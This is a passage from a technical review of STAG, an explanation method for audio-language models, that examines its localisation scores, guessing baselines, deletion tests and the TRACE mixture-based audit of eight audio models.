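A related doubt is whether the ten other methods had the benefit of smoothing. TAM did not, since its silence scores in the main comparison (85.19, 82.63, 82.03 and 80.81) are exactly those of the version with TAM's own filter. The main paper does not specify whether the other nine did. If the best competitor on each benchmark gained as much from smoothing as STAG did, STAG would lose about two thirds or more of its lead, and all of it on AudioSet-Strong. Grad-CAM is the most interesting case because its profile at the last layer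 may be the same projection that STAG uses.

The scores also depend on the matching rules. Allowing synonyms and similar phrases lowers STAG's localisation score on TACOS from 40.37% to 34.23%, and its scores on the other benchmarks by 0.48 to 2.33 points. Either the looser rules match some events to the wrong regions, or STAG is worse at locating sounds that a caption describes in different words from the annotation.

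### Eight models and eight sets of events

Each of the eight models wrote its own captions, and STAG located the events those captions described. The table shows the scores, in per cent, for three models on two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model | Matched events | Localisation | Silence | Event-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGrounding | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 787 | 41.97 | 89.06 | 57.05 |
| AudioGrounding | Kimi-Audio-7B-Instruct | 729 | 38.90 | 72.19 | 50.56 |
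| AudioGrounding | Gemma 4-12B-Instruct | 104 | 23.36 | 38.21 | 28.99 |
| AudioSet-Strong | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 17,826 | 37.64 | 84.60 | 52.10 |
| AudioSet-Strong | Kimi-Audio-7B-Instruct | 13,763 | 39.08 | 71.99 | 50.66 |
| AudioSet-Strong | Gemma 4-12B-Instruct | 4,113 | 18.43 | 42.36 | 25.68 |

Audio Flamingo 3 has the highest Event-F1 of the eight models on TACOS, and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B has the highest on the other three benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B also beats the 7B version on three of the four benchmarks. Kimi-Audio locates events slightly better than Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on AudioSet-Strong, but its maps show more activity for function words.

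Gemma's function words stay below the threshold at fewer than half of the positions, possibly because its final states give positive scores to almost every word. As in the earlier example with a shared vector, such an offset can change the profiles without affecting what a model writes. Gemma's low scores could therefore come from the projection rather than from poor use of the sound. Subtracting the average score over the vocabulary at each position would be a simple check.

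Comparing models is also difficult because a score covers only events that a model named and the matcher accepted. On AudioSet-Strong, Audio Flamingo 3 had 36,431 matched events, twice as many as Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on the same clips. The 500 AudioTime clips contain 1,000 events, but Kimi-Audio had only 265 matches and Gemma only 47. Cascone and colleagues therefore advise reading each score together with the number of matches, and note that the scores do not measure caption quality.

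Naming more sounds can lower a model's score. Suppose a clip contains a loud dog and a faint bird. For any model that mentions them, STAG locates the dog with an Event-tIoU of 0.7 and the bird with 0.2. A model that mentions only the dog scores 0.7, while one that mentions both averages 0.45, even though its caption is better and its map for the dog is just as good.

One solution is to compare models only on events that appear in every model's caption, but few would remain with Gemma included. Another is to give every model the same caption. STAG allows this because vocabulary projection gives a profile for any word and teacher forcing gives the probability of any text. The scores would cover identical events, but the maps would no longer explain the captions the models generated themselves.

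The model rankings also change between benchmarks. Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct has a much lower localisation score than Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on AudioTime (21.13% against 52.09%), but a higher one on TACOS (37.10% against 34.23%). The smoothing width does not explain this, because six positions cover the same time in both models. *SpotSound* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives about 40 milliseconds for each step of Qwen2-Audio's encoder, the same as in Qwen2.5-Omni.

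### When the caption and the label disagree

Cascone and colleagues show examples in which the model's word differs from the benchmark's label but is a plausible description of the sound, and in which STAG's map overlaps the annotated stretch. The matcher rejects such events. The paper suggests that scores based on matching may therefore penalise reasonable wording. However, the localisation score is an average over matched events only, so a rejected event drops out instead of lowering the score, and the average then depends more on events with conventional names.

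The instructions to AudioSet-Strong's annotators make such mismatches likely. Hershey and colleagues asked for the most specific label, so a snake's hiss should be labeled "Hiss", not "Snake". The general labels "Speech" and "Vehicle" became less than a tenth as common after the new annotation. When a caption mentions "a vehicle", the sound may therefore have only a label such as "Car". Whether the two words match then depends on the sentence vectors.

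Sounds that a model invents are left out of the scoring in the same way, because they usually have no matching label. The benchmarks therefore don't measure how reliable the maps of invented sounds are.

Even a correct match can score below 100%, because careful annotators may mark the same sound at slightly different times. With times precise to 0.1 seconds, two annotators might mark a 0.4-second bark 0.1 seconds apart, which would give an overlap of 0.6. The same difference would give an overlap of 0.98 for a car that takes eight seconds to pass. Short events therefore lower the highest score any method is likely to reach. This limit is easiest to estimate for TACOS, where 1,031 recordings have labels from more than one student. Scoring one student's labels against another's would show how far STAG's 40% is from human agreement.

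### What a guess would score

A localisation score is hard to judge without a simple baseline, and the obvious one is to mark the whole clip for every event. In the example with the dog that barks from 2 to 5 seconds, this would score 3/10 = 0.30, compared with 0.50 for the profile. The whole-clip score equals the share of the clip that the event fills, so it is high on benchmarks with long events. Cascone and colleagues do not report this score.

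Published statistics allow a rough estimate of what marking the whole clip would score on two benchmarks. In a 70-clip version of AudioGrounding, Sun, Zhou and colleagues found that the target sounds fill 26% of a clip on average. STAG's 42.45% is well above that, but Grad-CAM's 29.61% and TAM's 27.00% are barely above it. In TACOS as a whole, the average region lasts about 7.4 seconds and the average recording about 22, so marking the whole clip should score about 33%. Grad-CAM, the best of the ten other methods there, scores only 30.02%. STAG scores 40.37% with strict matching but 34.23% with looser matching, which is barely above the estimate for marking the whole clip.

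These estimates are uncertain because the events that a model names may be longer or shorter than average. The scoring also merges all stretches with the same label, which would raise the whole-clip score. The TACOS results add to the suspicion that event length accounts for much of the score. Qwen2.5-Omni in both sizes, Qwen2-Audio in both versions and Kimi-Audio all score between 34.23% and 39.50% for localisation on TACOS, even though their scores differ widely on AudioTime.

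For AudioTime, a more demanding guess is to mark every moment with any sound and ignore the word. Suppose the two events last $d_1$ and $d_2$ seconds and do not overlap. Marking both stretches for both events gives an average score of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d_1}{d_1+d_2} + \frac{d_2}{d_1+d_2}\right) = \frac{1}{2}$$

whatever the two durations are. A detector that separates sound from silence perfectly, but cannot tell a dog from a car, would therefore score 50% if the captions named both events. If the captions named mostly the longer event, it would score more. STAG's 54.42% is only slightly higher. STAG may well distinguish the two events and lose points on their boundaries, but the average alone cannot show this.

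This problem occurs in models that locate sounds from text. Xu, Dinkel and colleagues trained one on AudioGrounding, and it scored 28.3% on a stricter measure that requires the start and end of an event to be nearly right. When they replaced each phrase with a random phrase from the same clip, it still scored 19.6%. The model had mostly learned to find prominent sounds, whichever phrase it received.

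The same test would suit STAG. An experimenter would score the map of "dog" against the time annotated for the car, and the map of "car" against the time annotated for the dog. If the swapped scores fell to nearly zero on AudioTime, that would clearly show that each map is specific to its word.

Models trained specifically to locate sounds show roughly what scores are possible. *Towards Weakly Supervised Text-to-Audio Grounding* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to locate phrases using captions without any times. The model multiplies a vector for each moment of sound by a vector for the phrase, much as vocabulary projection multiplies a hidden state by a word's row, except that both vectors are trained for this purpose. Sun, Zhou and colleagues included two grounding models without a language model in their tests on the 70-clip version of AudioGrounding, and the better one had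 an average overlap of 51.4%. STAG's 42.45% comes from different clips and a different procedure, but it is respectable for a model that was not trained to locate anything.

Even such tools make mistakes on simple material. Xie and colleagues used the model from Xu, Ma and colleagues to check the order of the two events in AudioTime's test clips. It marked the order as wrong in 22% of the clips, although the mixing software had placed the sounds correctly.

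Guessing would score lower on benchmarks with shorter events. Sun, Zhou and colleagues built one with 400 recordings, in which the target sound lasts 3.9 seconds on average and the full recording lasts 54.2 seconds. Marking the whole recording would score only about 7% there, so a localisation score of 40% would be much stronger evidence than it is on TACOS.

### Scoring the frequencies

None of these scores measure whether STAG's maps pick out the right frequencies. Because the sound events had no annotated frequencies, Cascone and colleagues could judge this only by eye. Their main illustration is a synthetic beep, which they chose because it occupies a compact and clearly visible region of the spectrogram. They name the missing annotations as a limitation and call for new benchmarks that include them.

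Animal recordings are one possible source of annotations with frequencies, because biologists often mark calls by drawing boxes on a spectrogram. Each box has a lowest and highest frequency as well as a start and end time, and Event-tIoU extends easily to such boxes. Suppose a call fills bands 4 to 6 from 2 to 5 seconds, and the map marks bands 4 and 5 from 3 to 6 seconds. If each cell is one band by one second, the call covers nine cells, the map covers six, and they share four. Together they cover 11 cells, so the score is 4/11, or 0.36. Timing alone would score 0.50.

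Animal calls would still be an imperfect test. A call between 2,000 and 2,300 hertz lies within band 6, which is 707 hertz wide, so even the correct band would cover more than twice the call's range. Calls above 8,000 hertz lie outside the map. Captions may also read only "birds chirp" where the labels give the species, and matching the two would then require a table that translates between them.

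Scoring against boxes also favours STAG, which builds a map by multiplying a profile over time by a profile over frequency. A box has the same form because it covers the same frequencies at every moment. For a call that rises from low to high, STAG would mark high frequencies at the start and low ones at the end, where the call is absent, and a box around the whole call would count these areas as correct.

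Artificial mixtures avoid this problem. Xie and colleagues made the AudioTime clips by mixing separate sounds, so anyone who repeats the process can compute a spectrogram of each sound before mixing. Each cell of the finished spectrogram could then be labeled with the sound that contributes most of its energy. The labeled regions would follow a rising siren exactly and show which frequencies belong to the dog and which to the car while both are audible. The ordering clips would need changing, since their two events come one after the other and frequency matters most when sounds overlap.

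## Deleting the evidence to see whether the caption changes

The benchmark scores measure plausibility, so the evidence for STAG's faithfulness comes from a different test, which deletes the marked sound. Li and colleagues, who developed TAM, consider such tests invalid for models that generate text. An image classifier always gives a probability for "dog", so researchers can compare that probability before and after they hide part of the image. A captioning model may write a different sentence for every masked image. The word may vanish from the caption or follow different words, and then it makes little sense to compare its probability before and after masking. They also object to the amount of computation, because every token has its own map and needs a separate run for each amount of masking. With ten amounts of masking, a caption of 12 tokens would take 120 runs.

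### Scoring a fixed caption

Teacher forcing removes the first problem, because the experimenter scores the original caption even if the model would now write a different one. Several groups have tested explanations of image models in this way. Chen and colleagues kept the earlier tokens fixed when they compared EAGLE with competing methods. In *DEX-AR*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026) measured how much less likely a fixed text became as they replaced pixels. The amount of computation is also manageable if the experimenter makes one deletion per event instead of ten per token.

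However, a fixed caption can contradict the altered recording. After the bark is deleted, the model still has to continue from "A dog", which makes "barks" more likely. The probability of a fixed word also doesn't show whether the model would still choose it. A word that falls from 0.90 to 0.45 may remain the most likely, while one that falls from 0.40 to 0.35 may drop below another word at 0.38. STAG's test therefore scores the original caption and also lets the model write a new one.

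### STAG's deletion test

Cascone and colleagues tested STAG's maps for captions by Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, using 100 clips from each of the four benchmarks. The captions contained 1,025 events, and the test has five steps for each one.

1. Apply an Otsu threshold to the event's map to mark the cells with high relevance.
2. Resize this mask to the grid of the short-time Fourier transform, so that $\Omega_E[k,\tau]$ is 1 in marked cells and 0 elsewhere.
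3. Set the marked coefficients to zero and invert the transform to get a new waveform:

$$X_E^{\text{del}}[k,\tau] = X[k,\tau]\,\bigl(1 - \Omega_E[k,\tau]\bigr)$$

4. Score the original caption under teacher forcing. If the event has $n$ tokens, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ before the deletion and $p_1^{\text{del}}, \dots, p_n^{\text{del}}$ after it, their average change in log-probability is

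$$\Delta_E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log\frac{p_j^{\text{del}}}{p_j}$$

5. Let the model write a new caption for the altered recording.

In the invented example from the first section, erasing the bark lowered the probability of "dog" from 0.67 to 0.21 and of "barks" from 0.80 to 0.60. The log changes are −1.16 and −0.29, which average −0.72. Since $e^{-0.72}$ is about 0.48, the event keeps 48% of its probability.

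Cascone and colleagues describe step 2 only as resizing, but the resizing has to account for how the bands are spaced. STAG's bands get wider towards high frequencies, whereas a Fourier transform spaces its frequencies evenly. Bands 3 to 6, which contain most of the bark, run from 459 to 2,475 hertz. If the map's ten rows were stretched evenly, deleting those bands would remove the sound between 1,600 and 4,800 hertz instead.

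| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change for the target event | average of $\Delta_E$ over all events | −0.925 (95% interval −0.993 to −0.858) |
| Change for other events | the same calculation for each other event in the caption, averaged over all pairs | −0.562 |
| Confidence at least halved | share of events with $\Delta_E$ below $-\ln 2$, or −0.693 | 44.6% |
| Event gone | share of events with none of their words, in dictionary form, in the new caption | 59.5% |
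| Area removed | share of the time-frequency plane set to zero | 26.0% |
| Energy removed | share of the signal's energy | 37.3% |

Raising $e$ to the average log change gives the geometric average of the share of probability that remains. This was 40% for the target events (37–42% across the interval) and 57% for the other events. However, 55.4% of the target events kept at least half of their probability, so a minority of very large falls must account for much of the 40% average. If Cascone and colleagues resampled individual events to calculate the interval, its width implies that the log changes have a standard deviation of about 1.1, which is larger than the size of the average change.

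More events disappeared from the new caption than lost half of their probability, so at least 14.9% of events disappeared without such a loss. In some of these cases, a smaller drop was probably enough for another word to become more likely. Other events may only have been reworded, because "dog" counts as gone if the new caption mentions a puppy. The opposite error is also possible, since "an engine running" would count as still present if the new caption mentioned running water.

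### How specific the effect is

The comparison between target events and other events is the best evidence in this test. Each deletion affects the whole caption, and each event is the target once. If the masks had nothing to do with their target events, the target and the other events should lose about the same amount of log-probability. The target loses 0.363 more, which suggests that the masks do contain information about their own events. But the other events still lose 61% as much as the target, so the deletions also do considerable damage elsewhere. Cascone and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping sounds can cause such side effects.

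The size of the gap is uncertain because the two averages weight the clips differently. A caption with one event contributes one target change and no pairs, while a caption with four events contributes four target changes and 12 pairs. The figure for other events depends more on captions with many events, where deletions may have larger or smaller effects. Comparing the target with the other events within each caption, and leaving out captions with only one event, would solve this problem.

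STAG also has an advantage in the deletion test because of how it was built. The test sets parts of the frequency bands to zero and scores the same words under teacher forcing, and STAG chose the bands the same way. A map with the right bands but random timing might therefore pass. SPES has a similar advantage in its own deletion test.

### Deletions for comparison

The main paper by Cascone and colleagues reports no deletions of random regions, no masks based on time alone and no deletion scores for the ten rival methods. The table lists comparisons that would make the results easier to interpret.

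| Sound deleted | What a comparison with STAG's mask would show |
|---|---|
| a random region of equal area | whether it matters where the deletion falls |
| a random region of equal energy | whether STAG does more than mark loud sounds |
| the same mask moved to a random time | whether the timing is informative |
| all frequencies at the marked times | whether choosing frequencies helps |
| the region chosen by another method, with equal energy | whether STAG finds more important sound than that method |
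| the region with the lowest relevance | whether the sound that STAG ranks low is unimportant |

Comparing a mask with a random region of equal energy is a stricter test than comparing it with one of equal area. STAG's masks cover 26.0% of the time-frequency plane but remove 37.3% of the energy, so a marked cell has, on average, roughly 1.7 times as much energy as an unmarked one. A random region of the same area would therefore usually remove less sound. The random region should also be similar in shape to the mask, since thousands of scattered gaps may disturb a model more than a single block.

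The mask based on time alone is the most relevant comparison for STAG's main claim that frequency helps to separate sounds that overlap in time. If a dog barks while a car passes, removing all frequencies at the time of the bark should make both "dog" and "car" less likely. STAG's mask should lower "dog" by a similar amount and leave "car" mostly unchanged. If both masks have the same effect on "car", choosing frequencies has not helped to separate the two sounds.

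Random deletions can have large effects. In tests on an image classifier, *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) reports a deletion score of 0.13 for a random mask (lower is better). Four explanations scored 0.08, 0.10, 0.13 and 0.21, so one was no better than random and another was worse. OmniTrace's audio tests therefore subtract the effect of hiding random seconds.

A comparison between methods also has to control how much each one deletes. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, identified this problem in tests of methods that explain text models. One such test uses a word's relevance score as the probability of removing it, so a method with higher scores removes more words and can appear more faithful. For example, one method might give four words scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2,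 while another gives their squares, 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04. Both rank the words in the same order, but the first removes 1.6 words on average and the second removes 0.88. Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to whatever power makes all methods remove the same number of words on average, which in this example could mean squaring the first method's scores to match the second's. They then repeat the comparison at different averages.

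Otsu thresholds would cause the same problem with audio. They mark only a few peaks for raw attention, and deleting those would probably have little effect on the caption, even if they were in the right place. A fairer test would delete each method's highest-ranked cells until, for example, 10%, 20% and 40% of the energy was gone.

Bousselham and colleagues show why the lowest-ranked region is worth testing too. They replaced up to 90% of an image's pixels with an average value and measured the perplexity of a fixed text, which rises as the text becomes less likely. With the image model BakLLaVA on ImageNet photographs, Integrated Gradients scored 13.50 when they removed its highest-ranked pixels first, the second-highest score among nine methods. That test alone would have made Integrated Gradients look much better than it was. It still scored 12.77 when they removed its lowest-ranked pixels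 first, so the ranking made little difference. Their own method, DEX-AR, scored 18.10 and 2.48 on the same two tests.

A final reference point is the score with no usable sound. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which tests explanations of reasoning about images, rescales its scores so that 1 represents the original input and 0 the fully altered one. After masking, STAG's target events kept 40% of their probability on average. If silencing the whole recording would have left them with 35%, the masks caused 92% of the possible drop. If it would have left only 5%, the masks caused 63%. Without this reference point, it is unclear how much of the evidence STAG missed.

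### Why an event may disappear from a new caption

The 59.5% disappearance rate also needs a baseline, because a model can drop an event from its caption for reasons unrelated to the deleted sound. With a prompt for a single sentence, the model cannot name everything it detects, and a small change to the recording may change which sounds it mentions. In Sun and colleagues' example, the caption lost the real water along with the invented goat. If the model chooses its words by random sampling, events may disappear even when the recording is unchanged.

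As a baseline, Cascone and colleagues could calculate how often the other events disappeared from the new captions, without running the model again. The rate for target events would be strong evidence that the deletions were specific if only 20% of the other events disappeared, but it would mean little if 55% of them did too.

### Keeping only the marked sound

The reverse test keeps only the marked sound to check whether it is enough for the word. EAGLE's score combines this test with the deletion test, but separate results would be more informative when evidence repeats. If a dog barks twice and the map marks only the first bark, deleting that bark may have no effect, while keeping only that bark would show that it is enough.

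A map that marks the whole recording would pass both tests, so the size of the mask still matters. Keeping only the marked sound also creates a more unusual recording than deleting it, because with masks of STAG's average size, it would silence 74% of the time-frequency plane instead of 26%.

Running both tests over the full range of sizes provides a random baseline. A deletion curve shows a word's probability as the experimenter removes the highest-ranked regions, and an insertion curve shows it as the experimenter adds the same regions back to an empty input. For a random ranking, both curves average over random sets of every size, so the areas under them should be about equal. A good ranking should have a larger area under the insertion curve than under the deletion curve.

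In captioning tests by Chen and colleagues on the image model LLaVA-1.5, the gradient-based method LLaVA-CAM had an area of 0.530 under the insertion curve and 0.532 under the deletion curve. The two areas are nearly equal, so its ranking was no better than a random one. EAGLE did better, with 0.597 and 0.455, but its search optimises nearly the same quantities that the test measures. Plotting both curves for STAG would show how well it ranks parts of the sound, without depending on a single Otsu threshold.

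### Removing whole sources from known mixtures

In *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence*, Zhang, Li and Du (2026) avoided masks by mixing separate recordings and leaving out one source at a time. Their audit, TRACE, tests answers to yes-or-no questions rather than captions or relevance maps. It checks whether a model that correctly reports a sound also scores recordings with that sound higher than one without it.

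Zhang and colleagues took 192 clips from ESC-50, a collection of short environmental recordings, and arranged them in 64 groups of three different sounds. Two listeners confirmed that each clip contained its named sound and no other recognisable event. Each clip served as the target in some mixtures, combined with one or both of the others in its group. The researchers also varied how much the sounds overlapped and whether the target was 5 decibels louder than the rest, equally loud or 5 decibels quieter. This produced 3,456 four-second mixtures, which they gave to eight models.

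For each mixture, they asked whether the target sound was present and calculated the margin

$$M = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$$

A positive margin means that the model answers yes. They then repeated the question without the target and without each rival sound. Let $m_f$ be the margin for the full mixture, $m_t$ the margin without the target, and $m_j$ the margin without rival $j$. TRACE combines them as

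$$H = \min\bigl(m_f,\; \min_j m_j\bigr) - m_t$$

If $H$ is positive, every recording with the target has a higher margin than the recording without it. If $H$ is zero or negative, no single cutoff for answering yes could give the right answer for all versions of the recording, and Zhang and colleagues count the answer as a ranking failure.

In one mixture, a door creaks while someone walks. Qwen3-Omni-30B correctly reported the creak, with a margin of 3.63. Removing the creak lowered the margin to 2.87, and removing the footsteps lowered it to 0.88. The model was therefore more confident that a door creaked when given the footsteps alone than when given the creak alone. Removing only the creak would have shown only that the creak supported the answer.

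Across all models and mixtures, 18,911 answers were correct, and 6.3% of these were ranking failures (95% interval 4.9–7.8%). In 3.6% of correct answers, removing the target did not lower the margin. In another 2.7%, removing the target lowered the margin, but removing a rival lowered it at least as much. A test that removed only the target would have missed this second group, which makes up 42.5% of the failures.

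| Model | Correct answers (%) | Removing the target did not lower the margin (%) | Removing a rival mattered at least as much (%) | All ranking failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio 2 Mini | 68.4 | 11.3 | 4.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 74.4 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| MiMo-Audio-7B | 46.3 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 84.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 62.9 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
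| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 78.6 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 60.4 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with AHA | 72.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.2 |

The last three columns are shares of each model's correct answers. Most correct answers passed, including those of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the model used in STAG's deletion test. For comparison, an artificial detector that responded only to the total loudness of the sources failed in 45.0% of cases. Accuracy predicted the failure rate poorly, since Qwen2-Audio had the third-highest accuracy and the second-highest failure rate. Adding AHA, an adapter trained to reduce hallucinations, to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B did not change its failure rate, which was 3.1% on the mixtures it answered correctly both with and without the adapter.

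Wrong answers were much more common than wrong rankings. After Zhang and colleagues removed the target, the models still answered yes in 27.3% of the cases they had originally answered correctly. In most of these, the margin was lower without the target than in every recording that contained it, but still above zero. A higher cutoff could correct each of these answers, at least for its own mixture. This matters for STAG's disappearance rate because a model can respond to the loss of a sound and still report that sound.

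Failures were more common when the other sounds were louder relative to the target. Among mixtures that a model answered correctly at all three levels, the failure rate rose from 4.9% when the target was 5 decibels louder than the rest to 8.4% when it was 5 decibels quieter. Leaving out a source also makes a recording quieter, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test after restoring the original loudness, and the rate still rose from 5.2% to 8.0%.

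The kind of sound mattered even more. In the fifth of sound categories with the most failures, 22.3% of correct answers failed, compared with 0.8% in the fifth with the fewest. In a follow-up test, choosing different target recordings from the same categories reduced the gap from 20.9 to 15.7 points, so difficult clips explain only part of it. In another test with three models, changing the background sounds only moved the overall failure rate from 10.8% to 10.6%.

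### Why known mixtures are a cleaner test than masks

Let $D$ be the Fourier coefficients of a bark and $C$ those of a passing car, so that their mixture is $D + C$. Applying STAG's mask $\Omega$ leaves

$$(1 - \Omega)(D + C)$$

whereas leaving out the bark's recording leaves exactly $C$. The mask removes the part of the car's sound that falls inside the marked region and leaves the part of the bark that falls outside it. If the region contains 80% of the bark's energy and 30% of the car's, a fifth of the bark remains and the car is damaged.

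With a known mixture, the experimenter can be sure that the bark is gone and the car is intact. The resulting recording is also realistic, with no holes in its spectrum, so the model is less likely to be reacting to unnatural sound. This method doesn't work on ordinary recordings because nobody has the separate sources. Source-separation software can estimate them, but its errors would bring back some of the uncertainty.

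However, TRACE cannot replace a test of the maps. Removing a whole source shows whether the model used the bark, but not which moments or frequencies of the bark it used. Its questions also name the sound, while a caption request leaves the model to decide what to mention.

STAG's deletion test could be more informative if it used mixtures made from separate recordings, such as a dog and a car. After the model captions a mixture, an experimenter could delete the region STAG marks for the dog and, in a separate test, remake the mixture without the dog's recording. If leaving out the recording lowers the probability of "dog" much more than deleting the region does, some of the evidence for "dog" lay outside the region. The probability of "car" would help explain why other events lost so much probability in STAG's test. If it falls only when the region is deleted, the deletion probably damaged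 the car's sound. If it also falls when the dog's recording is left out, the model may have used the bark as a clue to a street scene.

Cascone and colleagues could apply TRACE's comparison to their existing results without new recordings. They have already scored every event after deleting the regions of the other events in its caption, so they could check whether deleting an event's own region lowers its probability more than deleting any other event's region does. The average gap of 0.363 does not show how often this happens, since a few events with very large gaps could produce that average even if many others failed the comparison.
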